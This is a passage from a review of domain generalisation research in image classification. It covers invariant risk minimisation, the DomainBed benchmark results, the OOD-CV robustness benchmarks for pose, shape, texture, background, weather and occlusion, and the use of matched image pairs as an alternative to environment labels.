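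The failure in this example affects the confidence of the predictions. All three classifiers choose the class that shape indicates, so each labels 90% of the test images correctly. The failure also depends on how often shape and colour are wrong. In the original setting, where shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour 10% or 20%, linear IRM finds the same solution as ideal IRM.

Kamath and colleagues also warn that IRM is extremely fragile when applied to a finite sample of images. Chance differences in the sample can make a predictor appear to vary even if it is invariant across the true distributions, so IRM's penalty can rule it out.

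### DomainBed

Most papers that proposed a new method reported that it beat ordinary training, but they used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test that kept these the same for every method.

The first version of DomainBed has nine training methods and seven image collections, each divided into three to six environments. Two collections consist of coloured or rotated digits. The others include photographs of wild animals taken at different places, and pictures of the same classes in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one environment in a collection and tested on the one left out, then repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random settings of each method for each test environment and ran the whole study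 three times.

Someone then has to pick one of the 20 settings, and the right choice is unclear when no images from the new conditions are available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Choose the setting with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training environments.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, and choose the setting with the highest average accuracy on the omitted ones.
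- Choose the setting with the highest accuracy on images from the test environment. A developer facing unknown conditions couldn't do this, so it serves only to show what a method might achieve with ideal tuning.

The table gives average accuracy over all seven collections under each rule, and also shows the coloured digits separately. CORAL, like the MMD penalty, makes the distributions of representations similar across environments. Group-robust training treats each environment as a group.

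| Method | Training images | Omitted environment | Test images | Coloured digits, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% |
| Group-robust training | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| MMD penalty | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 63.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% | 58.3% |
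| The same, within each class | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% | 62.0% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on the four collections Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect their larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain this. Some of the gains reported for earlier methods may therefore have come from comparisons with a weak baseline, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that those methods might improve with the same techniques.

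IRM's small lead in the third column comes entirely from the coloured digits. Without them, its average is about 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training. Much of that gap comes from DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in six styles, where IRM scored 36.0% and ordinary training 41.6%. On the rotated digits, which come closest to testing a change of pose, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 points under every rule. Ordinary training already scored about 98% there, which left little room for improvement.

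On the coloured digits, IRM's advantage depended on how the researchers chose the settings. IRM beat ordinary training by 11.7 points when they used test images to choose, but with the first rule it scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Colour is the more accurate cue in the 80% and 90% environments, so picking the most accurate setting there favours networks that use colour, which IRM's penalty is meant to discourage.

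The 52% for ordinary training is an average of three very different cases. When the hidden environment is the one with the reversed correlation, a network trained on the other two relies on colour and should be right about 10% of the time. In the other two cases, the reversed environment is part of the training data, and pooling largely cancels the correlation, so colour agrees with the label in only about half of the images. Ordinary training then needs no penalty to favour shape, which is right 75% of the time. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to the measured score.

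DomainBed compared penalties with a baseline that was already partly trained for invariance. Except on the digit datasets, every method was trained with random crops, mirror images, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such augmentation as a way to remove features, because it makes predictions more invariant to the changes applied. Their result is therefore evidence that penalties add little to augmentation, not that invariance is useless.

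### One nuisance at a time in real photographs

The environments in DomainBed usually differ in several ways at once. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) separated the factors in *OOD-CV*. They collected photographs of ten kinds of object, such as buses, chairs and aeroplanes, by searching for unusual combinations, and kept only those in which one factor differed from the training images. They also removed training images that looked too much like the test images. For pose and shape, they split an existing collection so that the training and test sets didn't overlap.

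*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the test set and added occlusion. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Factor changed | OOD-CV | OOD-CV-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| Pose | 73.8% (−11.4) | 76.1% (−7.8) |
| Object shape | 73.2% (−12.0) | 68.7% (−15.2) |
| Texture | 76.2% (−9.0) | 67.6% (−16.3) |
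| Background | 78.7% (−6.5) | 65.1% (−18.8) |
| Weather | 69.2% (−16.0) | 71.5% (−12.4) |
| Occlusion | not tested | 58.5% (−25.4) |

Every change lowered accuracy, but the ranking of the factors differed between the two versions. Background caused the smallest drop in the first version and the second largest in the enlarged one. The size of each drop evidently depends on which photographs the researchers found, so neither version is enough to establish that one factor is generally worse than another. The occlusion figure also comes from edited pictures, in which cut-out animals, plants and people covered 40–60% of the object.

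Combined changes caused larger drops than the separate changes added together. In the first version, an unusual pose caused a drop of 11.4 points and an unusual background a drop of 6.5, which add up to 17.9, but photographs with both caused a drop of 24.5. In the second version, the separate drops add up to 26.6 points, but the combined drop was 40.4. A classifier that seems fairly robust to each factor alone may still fail when several change together.

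The researchers then tried to improve robustness with three kinds of stronger data augmentation. AugMix blends each image with heavily altered copies of itself, style transfer repaints the training images with artistic textures, and adversarial training adds small disturbances chosen to cause errors. AugMix was the best of the three in the first version.

| Factor changed, first version | No extra method | AugMix | Style transfer | Adversarial training |
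|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Pose | 73.8% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.6% |
| Object shape | 73.2% | 73.0% | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| Texture | 76.2% | 82.1% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Background | 78.7% | 82.6% | 78.8% | 79.9% |
| Weather | 69.2% | 75.2% | 73.6% | 72.6% |

All three methods helped with texture and weather but slightly lowered accuracy on new poses and shapes. The losses of about half a point could be noise, since the score for new shapes varied by about two points. Still, none of the methods appeared to help with pose, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' suggestion that altering pixels can't imitate a change of pose.

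Both papers conclude that current methods have only marginal effects and can even reduce robustness. This understates the first version's results for weather, where AugMix recovered 6 of the 16 points lost. It fits the second version better, where AugMix raised accuracy by 3.0 points for weather, lowered it by half a point for texture and made almost no difference for pose. Style transfer lowered accuracy there for every factor except texture.

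Explicit 3D structure looked more promising, at least for the related task of estimating an object's orientation. NeMo, a network that uses a 3D model to do this, was within 30° of the correct orientation for 66.7% of ordinary images and 56.9% of those with new poses. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for the same task fell from 62.4% to 45.2%. A network that estimates pose can't ignore it, so this is some support for representing pose instead of removing it.

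These benchmarks tested augmentation and network design, but not IRM or similar penalties. They show how much accuracy an effective method could recover, and that common robustness training methods had not recovered it by 2023.

### Shifts that the benchmarks leave out

Defenders of IRM can reply that DomainBed rarely tests the problem IRM was designed to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves say that only the coloured digits have environments that change the relation between image and label. In the other collections, for example, a dog is labelled a dog whether it is sketched or photographed. A penalty against unstable correlations has nothing to correct if ordinary training isn't misled by one.

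Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding when people label pictures by looking at them, because the relation between picture and label is then often stable. They also expect ordinary training to find an invariant solution when some classifier makes no errors in any environment, although this could take data from many environments. On this view, their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), should help when training data are limited or when the available cues don't determine the label.

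Tests with reversed correlations support part of the reply. IRM's gain of almost 50 points on the coloured digits is far larger than any difference between the averages in DomainBed, and NuRD also did much better than ordinary training when correlations flipped. But the coloured digits were designed so that shape is a less reliable cue than colour during training. The result therefore shows that a penalty can help under such a shift, but it doesn't show that developers often face one.

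Another reply is that the benchmarks have too few environments. DomainBed trains on two to five, which by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count for linear models would be enough to handle at most four environmental features. This may explain why IRM did no better than ordinary training, but it is also a practical objection to IRM. Few developers have dozens of labelled environments, and those who do may find that pooling them works just as well. IRM is most useful when the environments differ enough to expose a spurious correlation but not enough for pooling to cancel it. The coloured digits meet this condition when the correlations between colour and label are 80% and 90% in the training environments, but not when one environment reverses the correlation.

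Behnam and Wang's 2026 results fit the same pattern. Their method beat ordinary training on reversed coloured digits, but its small advantage on PACS disappeared in the one test where they trained the whole network.

### Pairs of images instead of environments

Pairs of images that differ only in a nuisance factor, such as colour, carry more information than environment labels. IRM compares averages over whole environments, in which errors can cancel. In Kamath and colleagues' example, recolouring a single digit changes the output of linear IRM from 0.96 to 0.29, so a penalty on the difference between the two outputs would detect the dependence on colour.

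Pairs would also rule out the false solution in the two-city example, because its combined score changes when the same bus appears in two poses against the same background. If the pairs vary each environmental feature separately, a linear classifier can avoid the penalty only by giving all those features zero weight, even if every pair comes from one city. The number of environments no longer matters, but the pairs must still cover every nuisance that might change.

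In Huang and colleagues' robot experiment, a penalty on such pairs helped with views outside the training range, but not with views in the gap between training views.

Data augmentation already supplies matched pairs of images for changes that a program can compute, which may be one reason ordinary training did so well in DomainBed. To get matched pairs for pose, developers would have to photograph objects on a turntable or render them from 3D models. Ordinary training can also use the resulting varied images of each object, without an invariance penalty.
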